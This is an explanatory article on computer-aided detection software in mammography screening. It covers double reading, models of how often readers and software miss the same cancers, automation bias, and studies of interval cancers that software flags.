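# Computer-aided detection and double reading in mammography screening

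## How screening mammograms are read by people and by software

Mammography screening uses routine breast X-rays to find cancer early in women who have no symptoms. The images are hard to read, and even experienced readers miss cancers. To catch more of them, many health services have a second person read every mammogram, a practice called double reading. Software for computer-aided detection (CAD), which has been on sale since 1998, can also help readers by marking suspicious places on the images. Recent versions also score the whole examination, and some programmes have tried using them in place of one of the two readers.

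An ordinary examination consists of four images, one of each breast from above and one of each at a slant from the side. The reader is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images. Readers decide only whether to recall the woman, that is, to call her back for further tests because her mammogram looks suspicious. They do not make a diagnosis at this stage. Most mammograms do not look suspicious. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English programme, which invites women from 50 up to the age of 71 every three years, screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women.

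### Two kinds of error

A reader can fail to recall a woman who has cancer, or can recall a woman who has none. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not. Raising one tends to lower the other. A reader who recalls women at the slightest doubt will miss few cancers but will also recall and frighten many healthy women.

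Further tests soon reveal a false recall, but a missed cancer can take years to be found. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, since some tumours grow fast after the screen and others don't show up on an X-ray. Interval cancers are still the closest available count of misses, and a programme must wait for that count before it can calculate its sensitivity.

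Sweden has good recent figures. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI software. In the group without software, which had ordinary double reading, sensitivity was 73.8%, specificity was 98.5%, and 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer. Those numbers imply about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and the rest follows by arithmetic (rounded here to whole women):

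| Of 1,000 women screened | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With breast cancer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Without breast cancer | 15 | 978 | 993 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three in four of the recalled women do not have cancer, and two of the 980 women who get the all-clear are later diagnosed with it.

Numbers like these do not carry over well from one programme to another. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) drew on film-era studies in which double reading had a combined specificity of 96%. At that rate, about 40 healthy women per 1,000 would be recalled, compared with 15 in the Swedish figures. The studies also counted interval cancers over different periods, from one to three years, and sensitivity appears lower over longer periods because more missed cancers come to light. The number of cancers detected is also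 not enough to judge a programme by because, as NHS England acknowledges, some women are treated for slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. Finding more cancers is stronger evidence of an improvement if fewer interval cancers follow.

### One reader or two

In Britain two people read each mammogram. This double reading has been standard in Scotland since screening began there in 1990. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* describes it as widespread across the United Kingdom and reports that it finds roughly 10% more cancers. The readers need not both be doctors. According to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), the service has enough trained readers to read every mammogram twice because radiographers, who normally take the images, also read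 them.

Much of Europe also has two people read each mammogram. Programmes usually aim for the two to read independently, so that the first reader's opinion does not influence the second's. Practice varies, and the European Commission allows for programmes in which the second reader can see the first reader's opinion.

Two readers will sometimes disagree. The simplest rule is to recall the woman if either reader wants to, but then both readers' false alarms lead to recalls. Most programmes therefore add arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall. British guidance, *Breast screening* (2016), since withdrawn, left the decision to a single arbitrator or a small panel. Elsewhere the two readers discuss the case until they agree, which is usually called consensus, though many authors use "arbitration" and "consensus" interchangeably. Some programmes also use this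 step for examinations that both readers have flagged. Arbitration spares healthy women a recall, but a woman whose cancer was spotted by one reader may not be recalled if the arbitrator sees nothing wrong.

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. This is called single reading, even if the radiologist also consults software. American and European programmes wanted different things from software because they read mammograms differently. American radiologists had no second reader, so software could only add to what they had. European programmes already had a second reader, which was expensive. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading roughly doubles the human labour when the great majority of examinations are negative and many regions are short of breast radiologists.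 Software appeals to European programmes because it might take over some of the reading.

### Marking software: the R2 ImageChecker

The M1000 ImageChecker was the first CAD program for mammography approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* dates the decision to 26 June 1998. R2 Technology, a Californian company founded in 1993 to sell research from the University of Chicago, made the system. It cost $179,500, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). In the same report, Edward Sickles, then chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called it "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

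Mammograms were still sheets of film, so a laser first scanned each one to make a digital image. Pattern-recognition software then searched the image for two kinds of structure. Hologic, which had taken over the product by 2007, describes them for a later version in its *R2 DM User Manual* (2007). Clusters of bright spots suggest calcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that sometimes accompany an early cancer. Dense regions, with or without lines radiating from them, suggest a mass or a distortion of the surrounding tissue. Neural networks, programs that learn to classify from examples, helped to separate real lesions from normal tissue. The software marked each finding that passed this test with a prompt, which draws the reader's attention to that place on the image. In the 2007 version, the prompt was a triangle for calcifications and an asterisk for a mass.

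The number of marks depends on the software's threshold. Hologic offered three settings and tested them on its own collection of films, with 1,355 proven cancers and 445 normal examinations. The software marked 88% of the cancers at the strictest setting, with an average of 1.0 false marks per normal examination, and 93% at the most sensitive, with an average of 2.0. It did better on calcifications than on masses at every setting. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites a study in which the original M1000 averaged 2.06 prompts per case.

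Because cancer is rare, nearly all of the software's marks are wrong, even at only two marks per examination. At that rate, screening a thousand women produces about 2,000 marks. The women have perhaps seven cancers, so even if the software marked every cancer on both images of the breast, only about 14 marks would be right. iCAD (2023), the maker of a rival program called SecondLook, similarly tells users that 99.6% of all marks fall on normal tissue or benign findings. Nearly all the time a radiologist spends on the marks therefore goes to dismissing them.

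The FDA (1998) estimated that American screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it detected. In about half of the missed cases, the reader had overlooked the signs. In the other half, the signs looked benign. A mark from the software can help with an oversight, because the reader only has to look again, but it does much less for a reader who has already seen the spot and judged it harmless. Using data from the manufacturer, the agency reported that radiologists in studies of the device went from detecting about 80 in 100 cancers to almost 88. If marks correct only oversights, the most radiologists could detect is about 90, so this was close to the best result possible.

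### Read first, then look at the marks

The FDA approved the ImageChecker to bring regions of a mammogram to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. The radiologist first reads the mammogram in the normal way and forms an opinion, then turns on the software's marks and returns to the original film to see whether any marked area deserves a second look. Used in this order, the software can add suspicions but cannot influence the first search.

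In its list of warnings, Hologic acknowledges that its device does not mark some lesions, and tells users that they "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" (following it with further tests) if a mark is missing. iCAD goes further and instructs radiologists not to let the presence or absence of a mark influence their judgement of what a finding is.

This advice is sound but hard to follow. At Hologic's middle setting, the software left 35% of normal examinations without any mark and failed to mark only 9% of cancers. If it does equally well in a screening programme with seven cancers per 1,000 women, an examination without marks has less than a 2 in 1,000 chance of containing cancer. The absence of marks is therefore mildly reassuring, and a sensible reader who has seen thousands of such examinations may well relax a little. That is a problem for the few women with an unprompted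 cancer, meaning one that the software did not mark. Alberdi and colleagues count a cancer as unprompted if the software marks nothing at all or marks only other places. False marks are so common that a missed cancer can easily be in an examination with a couple of marks elsewhere.

### Deep-learning readers

Today's software instead uses a large neural network, which developers train on many past mammograms with known outcomes. The network learns from the images themselves which patterns are associated with cancer. The software also gives more detailed output. For example, according to a regulatory summary published by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy, MammoScreen 4 marks findings, classifies them as soft-tissue lesions or calcifications, and assigns a level of suspicion to each finding, each breast and the whole mammogram. Unlike the ImageChecker, it can also take a woman's earlier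 examinations into account.

The score for the whole examination is the important addition because a programme can use it to rank all its examinations from least to most suspicious, and so decide who looks at each one and how often. A mark helps only someone who is already looking at the image. There are four main ways to use such a system, and they differ in what happens to a cancer that the software misses.

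Visible support, in which the reader sees the software's marks and scores before deciding, is the closest to the old arrangement. The order of steps is less strict than it was in 1998, however, and many current products are for concurrent use, with the output available during the first reading. If the software misses a cancer, the reader has to find it without any hint from the display.

A programme can also use the software's score to decide how many people read each examination. In the MASAI trial, the software rated each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University, which ran the trial, confirms that the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. If an examination showing cancer gets a low score,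 one person reads it instead of two, and that reader may guess that the score was low.

In the most cautious design, the software plays no part until the reader has finished. If the reader calls an examination normal but the software gives it a very high score, an alert prompts another look. Yao and Chae discuss a French study of this design. If the software misses a cancer, the result is no worse than with ordinary reading, provided that readers do not grow careless because they expect an alert to catch their mistakes.

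Replacing the second reader with software saves the most predictable amount of work. One person and the software each read every examination separately, and people settle the disagreements. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, in which software replaced one of two radiologists. A person who reads without seeing the software's result cannot be swayed by it. But if only the person flags a cancer, the case goes to arbitration, and the arbitrators may well know that the software did not flag it.

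The American rule for marking devices covers only software that gives the radiologist visible support. Its text, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, excludes software that replaces a qualified radiologist's review or performs triage, which means using a score to sort examinations for different handling.

### Does the person still catch what the software misses?

All four arrangements rely on a person to make up for the software's misses, and the person might fail for two separate reasons. One is that some images are hard for both people and software. Dense breast tissue makes cancers harder to see on any mammogram, and Hologic warns that it also lowers the sensitivity of its software. Other weaknesses overlap less. The same software was worse at marking masses wider than 2.5 centimetres, but a radiologist is unlikely to need help with those. Alberdi and colleagues point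 out that a tool does not reduce errors if it gives correct advice only on cases the reader would have got right anyway.

The other reason is prompt influence, where seeing the software's output changes what the person looks at or decides. This influence can help, as the marks are meant to. When it leads people into errors they would not have made without the aid, psychologists call it automation bias. It can affect skilled users too. Hologic compares its product to a spellchecker in the passage on the benefits of CAD in its *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual*, and Alberdi and colleagues cite an experiment with spelling and grammar checkers in which the software's misses harmed the performance of skilled users more than that of unskilled ones.

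Some cancers can be hard for both a person and software to detect, even when each reads the mammogram independently. The software's prompts can also influence the person's reading, depending on how a programme shows the output and to whom. Either problem could make two checks little better than one. Evaluations of any of these systems therefore need to test whether the person still catches the cancers that the software misses.

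## The probability that two readers miss the same cancer

If two readers working separately each miss a quarter of cancers, both will miss one cancer in sixteen only if the second reader does as well on the cancers that the first one missed as on all the others. Engineers who build safety systems with backup parts face the same problem, because a backup is little use if it fails whenever the main part does. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the engineers' methods to a reader using marking software. They treated the reader and software as a single system, which fails when the reader does not recall a woman with cancer.

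### The parallel detection model

Their first model assumes that readers use the marks as instructed, only after their own reading. It splits the reader's work into noticing a suspicious feature and classifying it, that is, deciding whether it justifies a recall. The software helps only with noticing. A cancer escapes notice only if both miss it, and the probability of that is:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

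The product of the two average miss rates is the probability that both the software and an unaided reader miss a cancer if their misses are unrelated. The covariance corrects the product for any tendency to miss the same cancers. It measures how the software's probability of missing a cancer varies with the reader's from one cancer to the next. If the cancers that are harder than average for one are usually harder than average for the other, the covariance is positive and the pair misses more cancers than the product suggests. If each tends to detect the cancers that the other is likely to miss, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer.

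The full model also includes the probability that the reader looks at the right spot but wrongly dismisses it, an error that better marking does not prevent.

### Why working separately is not enough

The covariance term comes from research on computer programs. Some safety-critical systems run two or more programs that separate teams wrote for the same job, in the hope that the teams made different mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, review the evidence that this works. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million test cases in the 1980s, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that combined three of them were, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program.

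Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proposed in 1985 that separately written programs can fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. The same reasoning applies to mammograms. Suppose 70% of readers miss a faint tumour on a particular image. If the software and the reader work separately, the reader's chance of missing that tumour is 70% whether or not the software finds it, so their misses are independent for that image. But if we know only that the software missed a cancer drawn at random from a large set, that cancer is probably one of the harder ones, and a reader is more likely than usual to miss it too. Misses can therefore be independent on every image and still be correlated across all the cancers.

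This also applies to ordinary double reading. If both readers are drawn at random from the same pool, the same cancers are hard for both, and the covariance becomes the variance of difficulty across cancers, which is never negative. Two such readers will therefore miss the same cancer more often than independent readers would, unless every cancer is equally hard to see. Software doesn't read images as people do, so its covariance with a human reader could in principle be negative. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real pair of programs, and insist that developers measure the dependence. The same standard should probably apply to a program and a radiologist.

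The assumption of independence also matters for software that rules out low-risk examinations. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) used mammography data to project how well radiologists would perform with such software. Projections that assumed no correlation between radiologist and software agreed less well with the paper's copula models, which allow for correlation.

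### A worked example with 60 cancers

Data from a British trial of the R2 ImageChecker show how large the correction can be. Fifty readers examined mammograms from 60 women with cancer and 120 without, once with the software's marks and once without. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues re-analysed the results in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the marks, and easy otherwise. They set apart the six readers who were best at telling cancers from normal cases, and the table covers the other 44. The last row multiplies the two miss rates within each group of cancers, and the last column averages across the groups.

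| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers miss, without marks | 10.2% | 70.7% | 25.3% |
| Software misses | 17.8% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Both miss | 1.8% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

Allowing for the two levels of difficulty gives a 14.3% probability that both readers miss a cancer. This is nearly twice the roughly 8.0% found by multiplying their overall miss rates, 25.3% and 31.7%. The difference of 6.3 percentage points is the covariance between the two readers' misses. Almost all the joint misses are in the difficult group, which holds only a quarter of the cancers.

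In the same figures, the software missed 19 of the 60 cancers, and 11 of those 19 were difficult. A reader would miss about 45% of the 19, compared with 16% of the cancers that the software marked. The software did not cause this difference by influencing the readers, because they saw no marks.

A second reader would do about as well as the software here. On the same assumptions, two of the 44 readers working separately would both miss 13.3% of the cancers, compared with 25.3% for a single reader. Multiplying the two readers' overall miss rates would give 6.4%. Either kind of second check is therefore worth having, but it would catch fewer of the first reader's missed cancers than one would expect from its own miss rate.

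Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the cancers by how often readers missed them, so the readers were bound to do much worse on the difficult group, but the software was not. If its misses had been unrelated to the readers', it would have missed about the same share of both groups, and the covariance would have been close to zero. The gap between its miss rates of 17.8% and 73.3% is therefore evidence that its misses were related to the readers', although the difficult group had only 15 cancers and the 95% confidence interval for the software's miss rate on them runs from 45% to 92%. The trial also deliberately included many hard cases. Twenty of the 60 cancers were interval cancers that the original screening readers had missed, so the percentages do not apply to an ordinary screening programme.

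A direct count avoids the sorting problem. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) looked at all 2,994 decisions that the 50 readers made about cancers without the software's marks. The readers were wrong 741 times, and 427 of those errors were on cancers that the software had also missed. Reader and software therefore both missed the cancer in 14.3% of decisions, whereas multiplying their separate miss rates gives about 6.2%. The exact match with the table is partly luck, because the two analyses use different counts of the cancers the software marked. The direct count uses 45 of the 60, a figure that Povyakalo and colleagues also give, but their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 41. With either count, the readers and the software miss the same cancers much more often than they would if their errors were independent.

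### The sequential model

The 14.3% is also the lowest miss rate possible under the parallel model in this trial. Readers would have reached it if they had recalled every cancer that the software marked correctly and still found every cancer they had found alone. Instead, they missed 24.2% of cancers with the marks displayed, compared with 24.7% without, and 279 of their errors were on cancers that the software had marked in the right place.

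Strigini and colleagues had doubted from the start that the parallel model would hold, because it requires readers to perform the same with the software as without it, and nothing guaranteed that they would. A reader might judge a spot differently if the software marked it before the reader noticed it. Noticing and classifying may not be separate steps in the reader's mind, in which case nobody can measure how often each one fails. Readers are also instructed to examine the film before seeing the marks, but little stops a busy reader from looking at both together.

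Their second model, which they call sequential, therefore makes no assumption about what goes on in the reader's head. It only asks how often the reader fails when the software has succeeded, and how often when it has failed:

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) × P(Mf)

Hf means the human fails to recall a woman with cancer. Ms means the machine marks the cancer, and Mf means it fails to. The vertical bar means "given that". In the British trial the software marked 75% of the cancers, by the direct count, and readers who saw its output missed 12.4% of those and 59.4% of the rest. The formula gives 0.124 × 0.75 + 0.594 × 0.25, or 24.2%, which is the observed miss rate.

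This model is safer because it holds however the software affects the reader, and because researchers can measure all its quantities in a trial. But it explains less. The two conditional miss rates describe a particular set of readers, software and cancers, and may change if any of these do.

Better software can reduce missed cancers only to a certain point. Even if it marked every cancer, readers would still miss them at the rate P(Hf|Ms). This rate was 12.4% in the trial, and it would probably be higher if every cancer were marked, because the newly marked cancers would include many of the hardest to detect. Reducing it further would require a change in how readers respond to correct marks.

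### Telling shared difficulty from prompt influence

The gap between 59.4% and 12.4% has two possible causes, as Alberdi and colleagues explain in their handbook chapter. One is prompt influence, meaning that readers trust the software too much and stop looking when it shows them nothing. The other is shared difficulty, meaning that the same cancers are hard for both people and software to detect. The sequential formula combines both effects in one number, so the gap alone does not prove that readers trust the software too much.

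To separate them, we need to know how readers do on the same unprompted cancers when they have no software output at all. The British trial provides this, because every reader saw every case both ways:

| Share of cancers that readers missed | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancers the software did not mark | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All cancers | 24.7% | 24.2% |

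The "without marks" column shows shared difficulty. Without marks, readers missed 57.1% of the cancers the software failed to mark and 14.0% of those it marked, so most of the gap was there before the software could influence them. Comparing the figures across each row shows prompt influence. With the software's output in view, readers missed 2.3 percentage points more of the cancers it had failed to mark and 1.6 points fewer of those it had marked. Neither change was statistically significant. Both are in the direction expected if readers rely on the software a little, but on these averages alone the influence could be zero.

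A small average effect can also hide larger effects that cancel out. Povyakalo and colleagues estimated that the marks helped most readers on easy cancers and hurt the best readers on difficult ones. The trial also had only 15 unprompted cancers, too few to settle the matter. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) collected more of them for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They had a second group of readers examine the same cancers without the software to find out whether misleading output or hard images explained the first group's misses.

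The comparison needs a reading made with no software available. Recording each reader's opinion just before the marks appear and again afterwards could miss part of the software's influence. Alberdi and colleagues suggest in the chapter that a reader who knows the marks are coming may let a doubtful case pass at first, expecting the software to flag it if it matters. If no mark appears, the woman is not recalled. The reader has followed the instructions and changed no decisions, yet might have recalled her if there had been no software. For the same reason, reading the mammogram before seeing the marks does not guarantee an independent first opinion.

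### Why better software may not improve the pair

Once both effects are in the picture, it is no longer safe to assume that more sensitive software means fewer missed cancers. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures that they consider realistic in size:

| | Share of all cancers | Software misses | Reader misses if marked | Reader misses if unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
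| Difficult cancers | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these values, the sequential formula gives a reader miss rate of 18.9%. If the developers cut the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth, its overall sensitivity would rise from about 90% to 95%. But the reader would still miss 18.7% of cancers, because readers do nearly as well on easy cancers without a mark as with one. The same reduction in the software's misses on difficult cancers would lower the reader's miss rate to 17.1%, even though easy cancers are nine times as common.

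These results assume that readers respond to the marks exactly as they did before, but readers might come to trust the improved software slightly more. Out of 10,000 cancers, the improvement on easy ones prevents about 23 misses. The software still leaves 410 difficult cancers unmarked, and readers miss 90% of those. If the extra trust raised that to 96%, they would miss about 25 more, and the pair would do slightly worse than it did with the old software. A small change in the readers' behaviour can cancel the gain because it affects the cancers on which the software gives no help.

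Strigini and colleagues thought that readers might not adapt much to modest improvements in the software, because they see too few of its misses to notice a decrease. If seven women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, a reader meets an unprompted cancer about once in 1,400 examinations, and may not learn of it until much later. But the same rarity makes it hard to learn when to distrust the software. Alberdi and colleagues argue that experience may well teach readers to take the absence of a mark as a sign that there is no cancer, since this is nearly always correct. Readers will also learn to recognise the software's failures mainly on the kinds of cancer they find easy themselves, where they need its help least. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical argument by Bastani and Cachon that as AI becomes more reliable, it can become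 harder to give people an incentive to keep checking it.

Readers could also make mistakes without becoming less attentive. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who treats the software's advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on the same information as their own judgement. This counts the shared information twice and can make the pair less accurate than the person alone. In this model, too, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow that looks harmless and treat the absence of a software mark as an independent second opinion, when the shadow's faintness may have caused both to miss a cancer. The more the software and the radiologist have difficulty with the same cancers, the less a missing mark should reassure the radiologist.

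The best software for a reader may therefore not be the software that scores best alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985) reached a similar conclusion about alarms in cockpits and control rooms in *Systems with Human Monitors*. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm itself, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and its operator together. For mammography, Alberdi and colleagues propose making the software most sensitive to the cancers that readers tend to miss and allowing it to be less sensitive elsewhere, which might also reduce the number of false marks. Software with different weaknesses is no help, though, if it is also poor. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second program with quite different weaknesses can still fail so often on the first one's hard cases that a second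 copy of the better method would have been safer.

To tune software in this way, or to know whether it needs such tuning, developers have to count how often the software and its readers fail on the same cases. This count cannot be calculated from their separate sensitivity figures. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit of such shared errors for clinicians who use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the paper, no current reporting standard for clinical AI is known to require that these errors be reported.

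## Whether software and people miss the same cancers: studies of stored mammograms

The easiest way to count the errors that software and readers share is to run the software on old mammograms whose outcomes are already recorded. The readers decided years earlier without seeing the software's output, and the software works without their decisions, so these studies can measure how often the same cancers are hard for both to detect, but not how the software's prompts influence readers.

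### An early estimate from overlooked cancers

When screening finds a cancer, it is often visible in retrospect on the woman's previous mammogram. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, used such earlier mammograms to estimate how much marking software might help. Thirteen facilities supplied the mammograms that had revealed 1,083 cancers, along with 427 earlier mammograms of the same women. The cancer was visible in retrospect on 286 of the 427. Panels of radiologists read the earlier mammograms blind and judged that 115 warranted recall. The software correctly marked 89 of those 115, or 77%.

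Burhenne counted the 427 cancers as detections and the 115 as misses, which puts the original readers' sensitivity at 427 out of 542, or 79%. If the readers had also detected the 89 missed cancers that the software marked, sensitivity would have been 95%. On this basis, the paper concludes that the software could have cut missed cancers by 77%. This assumes that readers recall the woman whenever a mark falls on a cancer, and that they otherwise read as before and still find every cancer they would have found without the software.

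In the British trial of the ImageChecker, readers who could see the marks still missed 12.4% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 14.0% without the marks, a cut of about a ninth. The same cut applied to Burhenne's 89 cancers would mean finding 10 more, raising sensitivity from 79% to about 81%. That gain would disappear if the readers began missing just 10 of the 427 cancers they had found unaided. The British cases were unusually hard, so a ninth may be too low for ordinary screening, but the stored images cannot show the right fraction.

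Burhenne also found that 14 radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before they had the software and 7.6% afterwards. Burhenne took this as a sign that the marks would not cause more recalls, but the figures would be the same if the radiologists had dismissed nearly every mark.

Other groups made similar estimates. For *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that readers had passed as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis. They wanted further tests in 313 cases, but the area of concern matched the later cancer in only 177. The Radiological Society of North America announced in a press release, *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), that software had identified 71% of cancers missed by two readers. According to CancerNetwork's *CAD system boosts early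 detection breast cancer*, there were 52 missed cancers and the investigators had applied the software in retrospect, so nobody had yet observed the increase in detection described in the press release's headline.

Burhenne's 77% also overstates how often the software catches cancers that people miss. It covers only the missed cancers that other radiologists would have recalled. It excludes the fainter cancers on the other 312 earlier mammograms. It also excludes interval cancers, because the collection started from cancers found at screening.

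### Deep-learning software in 2020

Three large studies from 2020 compared deep-learning software with radiologists. Newer software has surpassed the programs they tested, but two of the studies still provide evidence on whether software and radiologists miss the same cancers.

McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, reported that a Google system reduced missed cancers by 2.7 percentage points on British data and 9.4 on American data, and also reduced false alarms. A program that misses fewer cancers than a radiologist might miss some of the same ones or entirely different ones, and averages like these don't show which.

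Salim and colleagues tested three commercial programs on the mammograms of 739 Swedish women with cancer and 8,066 without. Physician's Weekly reports that, at the radiologists' specificity, the best program found 81.9% of the cancers, the first reader 77.4% and the second reader 80.1%. The other two programs found about 67%. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, the best program and the first reader together flagged 88.6%, so both missed 11.4%. If their errors were unrelated, and the program's threshold was the same in both calculations, both would have missed only 4.1%. The program and first reader together still found more cancers than two radiologists did. Physics World's *AI rivals human radiologists at breast-cancer detection* shows cancers that the software found and both radiologists missed, and others that radiologists found and all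 three programs missed.

The DREAM challenge was an open competition in which 126 teams built software to read mammograms. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, found that no entry matched American radiologists. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, the best entry had a specificity of 66.3%, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. A combination of the best entries reached 76.1%, and a formula that added the radiologist's recall decision to the programs' scores reached 92.0%. Combining a weaker reader with a stronger one can improve on the stronger one only if some of their errors differ. The formula gave no benefit when it used the joint decision of two Swedish readers, perhaps because Schaffter and colleagues had tuned it on single readers. No radiologist saw the scores,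 so the study did not test whether they would improve radiologists' decisions in practice.

### Cancers that only one side finds

Recent studies are large enough to separate the cancers people found at screening from those they missed. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial program called Vara on Norwegian screening mammograms taken from 2004 to 2021. The interval cancers are the ones people missed. In the table below, a cancer counts as flagged if the software ranked the examination among the 10% most suspicious.

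In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested a later version of the Google system on 115,973 women from five English services. They followed the women for 39 months, so the cancers that people missed include those found at the next screen. The third column comes from *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026), a South Korean study of women who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. Their surveillance often included ultrasound as well as mammography, so their doctors could find cancers that the mammogram reader had missed.

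The English counts follow from published percentages. The last row multiplies the two overall miss rates.

| | Norway | England | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 7,789 | 2,001 | 454 |
| Both found | 5,546 | 800 | 205 |
| Only software found | 692 | 282 | 66 |
| Only people found | 431 | 76 | 38 |
| Neither found | 1,120 (14.4%) | 843 (42.1%) | 145 (31.9%) |
| Neither, if misses were unrelated | 4.6% | 25.8% | 18.7% |

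In all three countries the software did much worse on the cancers that people missed. In Norway it flagged 93% of the cancers people found and 38% of those they missed. The figures were 91% and 25% in England, and 84% and 31% in South Korea. The software is therefore not a fully independent second opinion, but it still found hundreds of cancers that trained readers had missed.

Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second reader with software. The human and software pair flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had flagged. This is a net gain of 191 cancers, but 35 of the 40 missed were high-risk. These counts were taken before arbitration, and arbitrators might have dismissed some of the 231, especially if the signs were too faint for either of the original readers.

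In four of the five English services, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so it is better to compare the software with the first reader. The software had higher sensitivity than the first reader (54.1% versus 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% versus 95.2%). Both sensitivities look low because the follow-up was long.

The cancers that the software misses tend to be small. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, searched 1,829 examinations from six European institutions for cancers on which people and a commercial program disagreed. They ended up with 15 that the software had missed and 11 that human readers had missed, and asked 14 radiologists to describe them. The median size was 9 mm for the software's misses and 21 mm for the human ones. The radiologists reported calcifications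 in 18% of readings of the software's misses and 27% of readings of the human ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The cases are few, and 10 of the 11 human misses came from one centre in Padua.

Other data support the finding about size. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the eight cancers that the software missed averaged 10.4 mm, while the 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16.2 mm. Kelly and colleagues found that their software outperformed readers most on lesions of 20 to 30 mm. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people more often overlook a lesion completely, while the software detects something but scores it just below the threshold. If so, lowering the threshold could recover some of the cancers the software misses, but it would also produce more false alarms.

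### Interval cancers on the earlier screen

Interval cancers matter most here because they are the ones that human readers, or the discussions and tests that followed, failed to catch. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran software on the earlier screens of 429 women in southern Sweden who were later diagnosed with an interval cancer. Two radiologists who knew the outcome then reviewed the images and checked whether the software had marked the right place. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that the software gave its highest score to 143 of the 429. In 83 of these, it had located the cancer correctly and the radiologists could see at least minimal signs of it. Lång and colleagues regarded those 83, or 19.3% of the total, as cancers that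 software might have helped to find.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a similar study of 514 British interval cancers by Muzna Nanaa, Fiona Gilbert and others at the University of Cambridge. The table lists these results beside those from Norway and England.

| | Software's setting | Interval cancers flagged | Flagged in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
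| Sweden (429) | Highest score | 33% | 19%, with visible signs |
| Britain, Cambridge study (514) | 89% specificity | 35% | about 26% |
| | 96% specificity | 24% | about 18% |
| England, five services (336) | 94% specificity | 25% | about 15% |
| Norway (1,812) | Top 10% of scores | 38% | not assessed |
| | Top 3% of scores | 19% | not assessed |
| | Top 1% of scores | 8% | not assessed |

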